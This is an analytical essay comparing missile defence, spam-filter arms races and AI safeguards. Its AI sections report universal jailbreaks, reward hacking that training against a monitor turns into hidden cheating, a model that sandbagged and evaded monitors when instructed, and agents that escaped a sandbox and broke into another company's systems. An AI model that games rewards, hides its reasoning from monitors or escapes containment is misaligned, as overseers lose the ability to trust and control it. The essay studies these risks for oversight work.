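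Software is one reason a round can take only weeks. According to Forces News' *Patriot-proof*, Patriot relies on algorithms tuned to particular weapons, so its makers can respond to a new flight path without building a new interceptor. American troops could also reprogram their later jammers. New hardware takes longer, even in wartime. The Geran-4, for example, took about a year to go from first sighting to regular use.

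Attackers at war also get feedback that Cold War missile designers lacked, because every attack tests the real defence. The feedback can mislead them, since a few attacks may all get through only because a launcher was empty. It can also help countries outside the war. Russia fires North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine, and Zelensky says Russia is constantly helping North Korea to improve them. North Korea has no Patriot battery to practise on, but its missiles now face Patriots in Ukraine. It won't learn much from this about the very different system that protects the United States.

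A countermeasure that is easy to copy spreads faster, and its owner may be less willing to use it. Britain worried about using Window because anyone who picked up the strips could see how to make more. By contrast, a country that recovers the wreckage of a Patriot interceptor is still years from producing one.

Defenders respond more slowly when the people who use a defence are far from the people who make it. Ukraine sends data from its Patriot batteries to the Pentagon and the manufacturers, but officials say the resulting upgrades often lag behind Russia's changes (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence*, 2025). American troops had a similar problem in Afghanistan. A former Marine staff sergeant told the Center for Public Integrity that his unit's jammers were usually broken and that nobody had trained its dogs to detect the main ingredient of the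 local bombs.

For a defence that uses up its ammunition, the slowest step is manufacturing more. Lockheed Martin hopes to be able to make 2,000 PAC-3 interceptors a year by the end of 2030, less than half of what Zelensky says Ukraine needs. Welsch finds that Russia keeps each pattern of attack for one or two quarters before changing it. At that rate, Russia will have changed its attacks another 8 to 16 times by the end of 2030.

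## How do senders of spam and other unwanted content respond to classifiers?

A spammer can change a message between mailings, and an email provider can replace its filter within hours. Neither has to manufacture anything, so how fast they adapt depends mostly on how quickly each side learns what the other is doing.

An email filter learns from many old messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. It finds features, such as particular words, that are more common in spam. This works well as long as new mail resembles the old mail. But when a filter blocks a certain kind of message, spammers have a reason to stop sending that kind, and the old messages then become a poor guide to new ones.

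*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers adapted to naive Bayes filters, which add up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. The filters worked well at first, but spammers learned to fool them by changing the wording of their messages. Engineers modified the filters to catch these changes, and spammers found new ones. The usual methods for handling changing data don't solve this problem because they assume the data doesn't change in response to the classifier.

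### The filter and the sender as players

Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest as a game. Let x be a message and let y be its true class, spam or legitimate. A spammer can turn x into a disguised version, A(x), before sending it, and the filter then gives its verdict, C(A(x)). Innocent senders change nothing. If P(x, y) is the probability of each kind of message, the two players try to maximise

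Filter's utility = Σ P(x, y) × [u(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

Sender's utility = Σ P(x, y) × [s(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here u is the value of a verdict to the filter's owner, which is negative when the verdict is wrong, and V is the cost of measuring the features that the filter uses. For the sender, s is the gain from a verdict and W is the cost of changing the message. The sender will disguise a message only if the lowest-cost way to get it past the filter has a cost below the gain from getting through. For example, a spammer won't alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything.

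The researchers tested this by comparing an ordinary naive Bayes filter with one that took the spammer's likely changes into account. They used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and, in the simplest version, lost one for each added word. The filter's owner gained one unit for each correct verdict, and lost one for each missed spam message and ten for each legitimate message blocked.

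| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add words, at a price per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at a price per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from missing about 20% of the spam to missing all of it. For each message it receives, the aware filter calculates which spam messages a sender could have turned into this one with changes worth making, and counts their probability as well. This almost completely cancelled the effect of added words, but synonyms still raised the number of misses by about three-quarters.

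However, the aware filter had two large advantages. It was given the exact penalty the spammer incurred for each change, and the spammer assumed the ordinary filter was still in use. The experiment therefore shows what a defender can gain by moving last with very good information.

Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on the linguistics list and tested them on a different collection of mail. The filters did only slightly worse than when they were trained on that second collection. In these tests, an ordinary difference in the mail reduced the filters' performance far less than a deliberate change by the sender.

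The aware filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages, because its design assumed that spammers were unlikely to send undisguised spam, so a message that looked like old-fashioned spam was more likely to be legitimate. It seems that spammers could exploit this by going back to their old messages. A filter's owner should therefore keep blocking old spam, much as the RAF kept dropping Window.

Blocking a legitimate message can be much worse than missing spam. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for this error from 10 units to 1,000, the ordinary filter blocked one legitimate message instead of two, but it missed 165 spam messages instead of 94, even when spammers weren't trying to evade it.

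They then let the game continue for many rounds, with the spammer adding words and the filter retraining on the latest mail. The filter's utility never settled but alternated between two values. The spammer added words that the filter rated as innocent, retraining made those words suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and the next retraining made them innocent again. This may be partly due to the design, in which each new filter learned only from the last round. A filter that also learned from earlier rounds might not have alternated so regularly.

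### How many attempts does the sender need?

A real spammer doesn't know how the filter weighs each word, but can send messages to a test account and see which arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many such queries a spammer needs to find a message that gets through with close to the smallest possible change from the one they wanted to send. They studied linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes filters, which add up the weights of a message's features and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

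They proved that if the features are continuous quantities, an attacker can find a successful attack whose cost is as close as desired to the minimum. They also proved that if each feature is either present or absent and every change costs the same, the attacker can find one with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In both cases the number of queries is polynomial in the size of the problem, so it grows at a manageable rate as the filter gets more complicated.

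Another of their theorems shows that when features are either present or absent, finding out whether a particular feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for large filters. This helps the defender less than it seems to, because an attacker doesn't need to know whether each feature matters. A spammer can therefore beat a filter without understanding most of it, which weakens defences that rely on complexity or secrecy.

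Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients, and attacked each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists. A typical successful run took between about 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list, and the worst case took almost 6.5 million. In over half of the successful runs, the message found cost no more than 17% above the minimum, and it never cost more than 50% above it. The attack failed at the first step in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, although Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could probably get round this.

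Suppose a provider closes an account if it sends more than 1,000 messages a day, a limit invented for this example. An attacker with one account then needs nine days for 9,000 queries and almost nine months for 261,000. If the provider retrains the filter every week, the filter may change before the attacker finishes studying it. Lowd and Meek left open whether the old knowledge would still help, which depends on how much the filter changed. They designed their method for simple proofs rather than speed, so a spammer with some experience would need fewer queries.

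### Keeping the sender guessing

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither the attacker nor the defender would want to change alone. In most cases of interest, they found no equilibrium in which the defender always uses the same classifier. If the threshold is fixed, the attacker stays just below it, which gives the defender a reason to move it.

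In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, an attack v brings the attacker a reward R(v) even if the defender detects it, but detection carries a fixed penalty c, so a detected attack yields R(v) − c. The defender wants to detect attacks but is also penalised for false alarms. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that this defender can do as well as possible by choosing at random among threshold rules, which flag everything above a certain reward to the attacker. With ten possible kinds of attack, the defender then has only 11 thresholds to consider instead of 1,024 ways to decide which kinds to flag.

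Suppose a fake-news publisher can post mild, strong or outrageous stories, which bring in $100, $150 and $200 respectively before anyone checks them. A ban costs the publisher $200 in future income. These figures are invented. The platform can mix its thresholds as follows.

| Story | Reward | Chance of a ban | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | $100 | 0% | $100 |
| Strong | $150 | 25% | $100 |
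| Outrageous | $200 | 50% | $100 |

To get these chances, the platform flags both strong and outrageous stories a quarter of the time, only outrageous ones another quarter, and nothing the other half. The publisher then gains nothing by posting outrageous stories rather than mild ones. At equilibrium the publisher also partly copies honest users. If they post strong stories twice as often as outrageous ones, so does the publisher.

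Randomising the threshold deters publishers here only because a ban costs them enough money. To deter outrageous stories, the chance of a ban has to rise by the extra reward for posting them divided by what the publisher loses when detected, which is $100/$200, or 50 percentage points. If a banned publisher could open a new account for $50, the chance would have to rise by 200 percentage points, which is impossible, so the publisher would post outrageous stories every time, whatever thresholds the platform used.

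Dritsoula and colleagues say their model does not fit spam blocked before delivery, because the spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. It fits fake news and malicious apps better, since these can make money before the platform removes them. Dritsoula and colleagues also assume that each side knows the other's rewards and costs. The general reason to randomise, that attackers can exploit a fixed threshold, probably applies to spam too, but the proof about thresholds does not.

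### When defending costs more than it saves

Some defences make a classifier less accurate at its ordinary work. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) examines image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice. The standard defence is to train the classifier on such altered pictures. In one well-known model, this cut accuracy on normal pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%.

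Let a be the accuracy that the defence costs on normal inputs and b the accuracy that it adds on attacked ones. If every error is equally bad, the defence is worth having only when attacks make up more than

a / (a + b)

of all inputs. Samsinger and colleagues put the break-even point at about 17% for that model and about 10% for a second set of defences. In the second set, the version that its designers recommended was the best choice only if attacks made up more than about 30% of inputs.

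They think the real share of pictures that are attacked may be as low as 1%. Suppose the defence lowers accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on normal pictures, as in the first model, and raises it by 40 points on attacked ones, a round number chosen for illustration. Of 10,000 pictures, 9,900 are normal, and the defence gets about 782 more of them wrong. It gets 40 more of the 100 attacked pictures right, so the total number of mistakes rises by about 742.

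This result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. With the same figures, the defence would be worth having at 1% if a successful attack did about 20 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, which could easily be true of a security camera. For spam, blocking a legitimate message is often worse than missing a spam message, and Dalvi and colleagues treated it as 10 to 1,000 times worse.

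Under a rule given by Samsinger and colleagues, if failed attempts carry no penalty, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the reward. The invented spammer who sent undisguised messages followed this rule. When an attempt costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success is enough, so a low success rate alone doesn't make attackers stop.

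### Honest people have to adapt too

In Dalvi and colleagues' game, only the spammer changes anything. But legitimate senders also want their messages delivered, and loan applicants want a good credit score whether or not they intend to repay. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), lets everybody respond. One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, the Contestant, sees it and may alter his features, which takes money or effort. The Jury wants to classify him correctly by his original features.

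A school might notice that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their goal.

The Jury can allow for this by setting a higher bar. As an invented example, suppose a place at a school is worth $200 to every family and a book costs $2, so a family will buy at most 100 books to get in. If the school wants families who really own more than 150 books, it should ask for 250. A family with 160 books will buy the 90 it needs, but a family with 140 won't buy 110, so the school gets every decision right.

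The deserving family with 160 books, however, has spent $180 on books it didn't want. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost that people who deserve a positive verdict must incur to get one. They proved that if an institution becomes more accurate than it would be under a rule that ignores gaming, the social burden also rises. The proof assumes that it always costs more to look like a better candidate, which seems reasonable for loans.

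The school could compromise by asking for 200 books. The family with 160 would then pay only $80, but the school would wrongly admit families with between 100 and 150. Milli and colleagues think institutions should often choose a point between the two extremes. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution makes its classifier more robust. Similarly, a small charity whose newsletter looks like spam may have less time than a large company to find out why its mail isn't arriving.

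How easily the Jury can find the best rule depends on how the cost of a change is calculated. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for separable costs, where the cost is the difference between a value for the new state and a value for the old one, as in the books example. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this assumption strong and somewhat unrealistic. Hardt and colleagues showed that without it, even getting reasonably close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can be hard even to find a rule that is better than its close neighbours. A defender facing complicated opponents therefore can't expect to calculate the best filter in advance and has to settle for one that works fairly well.

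### Does retraining ever settle down?

Most defenders repeatedly retrain the classifier on recent data instead of solving a game. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions under which this process converges. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

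The data a classifier receives once it is in use depend on its settings. Retraining chooses the settings that work best on the data received under the previous settings. A classifier is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it receives in use leaves its settings unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues found a condition that guarantees this outcome. Let ε measure how far the data can shift when the classifier changes by one unit. The ratio β/γ, which comes from the shape of the error function, limits how far the retrained classifier moves when the data shift by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable classifier if

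ε × β/γ < 1

This closely resembles the condition rs < 1, under which a cycle of spending fades. If the product here is 0.8, the distance from the stable classifier falls to at most about 11% of its original value after ten rounds.

If the condition fails, retraining may go on for ever. In their simplest counterexample, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction. The spam equivalent would be spammers who advertise watches whenever the filter is stricter about pills, and pills whenever it is stricter about watches. A filter that retrains on the latest spam will always be strict about the wrong product. Being equally strict about both would work better, but retraining alone would never produce that filter.

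A stable classifier is the best one for the spam that senders write in response to it, but senders might respond to a different classifier with spam that is easier to catch. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable classifier is close to the best one overall if senders respond weakly and the error function meets certain mathematical conditions.

Later work has relaxed the conditions. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, describes similar results for several competing classifiers and for data that respond gradually, though these results still assume that the data respond in a fairly regular way. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the earlier conditions and connects stability to a broad class of learning methods, those that do nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice. Even so, a single filter doesn't always settle down,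 because in the counterexample no stable filter exists.

The convergence results offer spam fighters limited reassurance, partly because attackers who seek profit can respond in jumps, as the invented spammer did when faced with a stronger filter. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes people's responses change smoothly and does not derive those responses from what people want.

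The other assumption, which Perdomo and colleagues state explicitly, is that the same classifier always produces the same data. This may be roughly true of loan applicants, but spammers learn. If a provider brought back its filter from five years ago, senders could respond with tricks they had found since then. The theory describes opponents who choose from a fixed list of responses, but the history of spam filters suggests that the list keeps getting longer.

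### From simulated senders to real ones

Attackers adapt to classifiers, and so do ordinary borrowers. Dritsoula and colleagues cite the history of spam filters and work by Sommer and Paxson on why machine learning performs poorly against real attackers. Sommer and Paxson found that the most common pitfall is that attackers adjust their activity to avoid detection. In lending, Milli and colleagues report that even creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines to improve their scores.

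How much accuracy a working filter loses this way is harder to estimate. Dalvi and colleagues, like Lowd and Meek, used real email but simulated the evasion. Hardt and colleagues did the same with spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the researchers had misjudged how hard it would be for spammers to make changes. These experiments show how vulnerable a filter is to a competent opponent, but not how many spammers are competent or how soon they target a particular filter.

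The simulated spammer knew the filter perfectly and disguised every message in the best possible way, so the rise in missed spam from 20% to 100% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. A provider could measure how quickly a filter really declines by leaving one filter unchanged, retraining another every week, and comparing both on new mail for a year or more. Ordinary changes in what people write about would also contribute to the difference, so the provider would need to check whether spam had changed more than legitimate mail.

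### What is different about missiles

A spammer can make many attempts with little effort and learn something from each one. Lowd and Meek's simulated attacker could run thousands of trials because each trial was just an email. Spammers have little of the difficulty that missile designers face in testing decoys against an enemy's defence.

A successful disguise is even easier to copy than Window was. A spammer who uses one reveals it to every recipient, and other spammers can adopt it the same day. If users report the messages, the defender may also receive thousands of examples within hours and can use them to retrain the filter. A widely used disguise may therefore stop working sooner than one used sparingly.

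Unlike Ukraine's Patriot batteries, which ran out of ammunition, filters can check another million messages at little extra cost. An attacker can still overload the people who review complaints or doubtful cases, because their number doesn't grow with the volume of mail.

Whenever an email provider changes its filter, it has to worry about blocking legitimate messages, a problem missile defenders rarely have. This limits how far the provider can use its advantage in speed.

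But unlike a country defending its cities against nuclear missiles, the provider can tolerate some failures, learn from the spam that gets through and do better the next day.

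## Does the same cycle apply to safeguards and monitors on AI models?

People who try to get round an AI model's safeguards are in much the same position as spammers, and they too can make many attempts with little effort. But a company whose model might help someone make a biological weapon can't tolerate missed attacks as readily as an email provider can. The comparison with spam is harder to make when a monitor watches the model itself, because the developer is still training that model, and training can make the monitor less useful even if nobody is trying to evade it.

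### People against safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers that screen what users type and what the model writes. A jailbreak is an attack that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests to the same model, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards by attacking them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. In tests on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public in one leading model. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack.

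A fortyfold increase in effort is real progress, but from a very low base. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour (an invented rate), the price of a jailbreak rose from about $33 to $1,400. That might deter the curious, but probably not a government or a well-funded criminal group. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts. It also points out that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

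AISI did not name the two models, so they may come from different companies, and the comparison may not show how fast any one developer improved. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The amount of work the developer had put into the defences mattered most.

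The hours it takes to find a jailbreak are also different from the length of the cycle. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can repair the model as soon as it learns of a jailbreak. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find might therefore work for an afternoon or for a year, depending on how soon the developer notices it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no hours of effort to compare with AISI's. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing and against new automated attacks. The new attacks are the more informative test, because defences tested only against fixed attacks have done worse against attackers who adapt.

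### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests while handling unsafe ones more safely. If so, it has reduced both misses and false alarms instead of trading one for the other. But the overview gives no rate for wrongful refusals, and when harmful requests are rare, even a very low rate can mean that most refusals are wrongful.

In an invented example, users send a model 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of those. If it also blocks one harmless request in a thousand, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, or 111 for every harmful one. If the developer instead applies the classifier only to a suspicious 1% of users, who send 1% of the requests but half of the harmful ones, it blocks 45 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, or roughly two harmless requests for every harmful one. OpenAI does something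 similar with Astra, which it has trained to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. However, an attacker who looks like an ordinary user faces the weaker defence.

How much a safeguard interferes with useful work also depends on the subject. AISI notes that it is easier to defend against a category of misuse without such interference when the category has few legitimate applications. Classifying requests is harder in computer security than in biological weapons, since the people who repair software ask many of the same questions as the people who attack it.

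The clearest figure for computing costs is for monitoring a model's own behaviour rather than screening its users. OpenAI's system checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A developer that spends $1 billion on running those models would therefore pay about $200 million more to monitor them. It would pay this whether or not anything went wrong, while an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once and can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness.

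### Moving to an open-weight model

A user who can't get past the safeguards on one model can switch to another, most likely an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and AISI found that users can cheaply remove or disable the safeguards on these models. This displacement is easier than it was for hijackers, who had to learn a different kind of attack.

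The user's main constraint is that open-weight models are less capable. AISI, using outside data, put them four to eight months behind the best closed models in late 2025. Edwards and Emberson, of the research organisation Epoch AI, put the gap at about four months in May 2026. So even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would keep a new capability from a patient attacker for only months, unless the developers of open-weight models found a way to withhold it too. There is early evidence that they can do this by leaving certain harmful material out of the training data, but AISI considers it unclear how well that works in practice.

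These gaps are in general ability. An open-weight model may lag further behind in one dangerous field and hardly at all in another. An attacker who needs only the abilities of last year's best model doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to match this year's.

AISI still thinks strong safeguards on the leading models are useful, because they give everyone else time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". A missile shield wouldn't be worth buying if the enemy was certain to beat it in four months, but four months may be long enough for defenders to repair a lot of vulnerable software if they can use the new model and attackers can't.

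### When the monitored system is in training

Developers now monitor what models do as well as what users ask of them. A modern model usually writes out its reasoning step by step before it acts. A monitor can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that the model is about to cheat or break a rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes that intention down.

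Much of the trouble starts in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Sometimes the model gets a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer can use a monitor to detect this and take away the reward. But this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains. A monitor that works well early in training may therefore no longer detect the cheating by the end.

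An invented example shows how this can happen without anybody intending it. Suppose a model works honestly in 90% of its attempts, cheats visibly in 9% and cheats in a way the monitor can't see in 1%. Honest work passes half the time, and cheating always passes, but the monitor catches every visible cheat and those attempts earn no reward. Each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

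| Rounds of training | Honest work | Visible cheating | Hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 74% | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 8% | 0% | 92% |

The monitor raises no alarms after the first round, so a developer who looked only at the alarms would think it had stopped the cheating. If honest work succeeds with probability s, the ratio of hidden cheating to honest work grows by a factor of 1/s each round, so it doubles when s is one half. If honest work always succeeded, hidden cheating would stay at about 1%. The pressure towards hidden cheating therefore comes from tasks where cheating succeeds more often than honest work.

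Now suppose the developer keeps the monitor but doesn't let its verdict affect the reward. After ten rounds, 89% of attempts are visible cheating, 10% are hidden cheating and 1% are honest. The model behaves even worse than before, but the monitor flags the visible cheating, so the developer knows that the tasks need fixing.

In real training, a penalty for visible cheating may also discourage hidden cheating, because the same network produces both. Still, the example shows why a developer might not want to use a monitor's output to score the model during training.

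OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. One of its guidelines is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't produce models that evade monitoring of it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. Graders can still reward cheating they miss in the model's actions, so hiding the reasoning from them protects only the monitor that reads the reasoning.

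The rule against grading a model's chain of thought is easy to break by accident. Graders read the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. This is reassuring about those models but weak evidence about what heavier or longer grading would do.

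Researchers are also looking for ways to reverse the damage. Hu and Ward's group confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then deletes those parameters after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect, though the group tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a different approach, an added training stage that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. For a model equally likely to answer yes or no, the mutual information is one bit if the reasoning always reveals which, and zero if it reveals nothing. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Monitorability improved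 in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a model like Astra, and reasoning that predicts an answer well may still leave out why the model chose it.

### Did training make Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose without being noticed, it succeeded. When they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors. The testers found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to evade detection, so they measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency.

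This change can't be called a Soviet-style response to the monitors under the test that Wohlstetter's criticism calls for, because nobody has shown that Astra would have been easier to monitor if OpenAI had trained it without them. Greater ability may be enough to explain the change. AISI had already warned in 2025 that more capable models might do complicated tasks while writing down fewer steps, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, says that models in general became harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

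Astra's design is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so can do more work without writing it down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

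Lower monitorability also makes a drop in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, but it caught only 40 with Astra. Astra might have misbehaved 50 times, with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or 100 times, with the monitor catching only 40%. The flag count alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved, including separate tests of whether it respects security boundaries, so at least part of the drop probably reflects better behaviour.

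Developers could test whether a defence caused an adaptation much better than historians of the Cold War can. They could train two copies of a model, let a monitor's verdict affect the reward of only one, and then test both with a new monitor. The difficulty is that this would be expensive with a frontier model.

### Rounds without an attacker

OpenAI has been through something like an action-reaction cycle with its own models, which it describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

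A more serious failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and tested the new system on a replay of the recorded activity. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

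The replay used a fixed attack, like testing a spam filter on last month's spam. A live test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a network error. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay, but it is only one case, and nobody can count the incidents that a monitor missed and no one has since discovered.

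### What carries over from missiles

McNamara could estimate what the Soviet Union would have to spend to counter Nike-X. A model in training has no budget, so it can't decide that evading a monitor is too expensive. The developer pays for both the monitor and the training that may teach the model to evade it. The cost-exchange ratio is therefore meaningless for a model in training, although it still makes sense for people who look for jailbreaks.

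A model also has no equivalent of the number of warheads that must reach their targets. The nearest thing is the reward, which the developer wrote and can rewrite. Training can favour behaviour that a grader misses without anyone deciding to evade the grader, whereas Soviet planners had to anticipate a shield and decide to beat it. They could react to a defence that did not exist yet, but training pressure comes only from graders already in use. That may become less true as models get better at recognising tests, an ability OpenAI wants developers to track.

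Monitors on AI models face much the same discrimination problem as missile defences, which have to pick out a warhead among balloons. AISI found that monitors sometimes can't tell a model that is underperforming on purpose from one that has made an honest mistake, and that harder tasks produce more honest mistakes.

The biggest difference is that the United States could not redesign Soviet missiles, while a developer can retrain its model or refuse to release it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. But a developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a competitor, so the rivalry between developers is probably the closest parallel to the rivalry between the superpowers. Fortune quotes a reply to OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, raised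 this problem, warning that others might adopt less legible designs "even if OpenAI doesn't go further".

OpenAI has since proposed that the first safety threshold shared between developers should concern monitorability. The developers would have to agree on how to measure it, and Goodhart's law would apply to the measure as soon as a model's release depended on it.

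## When is a defence worth deploying if it will be evaded?

A defence can be worth having even if attackers will get past it and spend less than the defender. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and war, recalls being asked whether he would buy a $100 bulletproof vest to protect himself from a five-cent bullet. Anyone who valued their life would buy the vest, even though it costs 2,000 times as much as the bullet. The ratio matters to the gunman, who has to decide whether the bullet is worth buying.

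The vest would be a worse purchase if it made the gunman fire more often. Leaving its price aside, a defence reduces the harm a defender should expect if

L × G × P < 1

where L is the share of attacks that get through, G is how many times larger the attack becomes because of the defence, and P is how many times likelier it becomes. Suppose a shield lets 10% of warheads through and the attacker replies by doubling its force. The product is 0.2, so the shield still removes four-fifths of the harm. If the attacker also finds a trick that raises L to 50%, the product is 1 and the shield has achieved nothing. (These figures are invented.)

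### Thin defences

A thin defence, like McNamara's light shield against China, is meant to stop a weak attacker without alarming a strong one. The first stage of Golden Dome, due by 2028, has a similar aim. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests it could be much like the existing Alaska system, with Patriot and THAAD batteries and extra protection for Washington and the US Strategic Command.

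Even a small attack could be too big for it. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* gives these examples.

| Attack | Missiles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch | 1 | 5 to 10 |
| Limited strike by Russia or China to coerce the United States | 12 | 60 |
| Unauthorised launch by a Russian submarine | 16 | About 100 |
| Full-scale North Korean attack in the near future | 20 | Several per missile |

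If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, its 44 interceptors could handle the accidental launch if it included no decoys, but not any of the others.

Supporters of missile defence hope that a shield will discourage weak states from building missiles at all, but the thin shield that the United States built did not deter North Korea. Spring (2000), in *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race*, a Heritage Foundation paper, expected North Korea to lose interest in expensive missiles that probably wouldn't get through. The American Physical Society estimates that North Korea now has more than a dozen liquid-fuelled ICBMs. This doesn't fully refute Spring, because he wanted a more ambitious shield with weapons in space.

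A strong opponent also has to believe that the defence will stay thin. A 1999 law restricted the United States to defending itself against a limited attack, but Congress deleted the word "limited" in 2016, as the American Physical Society points out. Even without that change, the defence would have to grow as the weak attacker's arsenal grew. If North Korea builds the 50 ICBMs that American military intelligence expects by 2035, the United States will need 200 interceptors to fire four at each missile, even if each carries only one warhead. China can't be sure that those interceptors would be used only against North Korea.

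### Making the attacker pay

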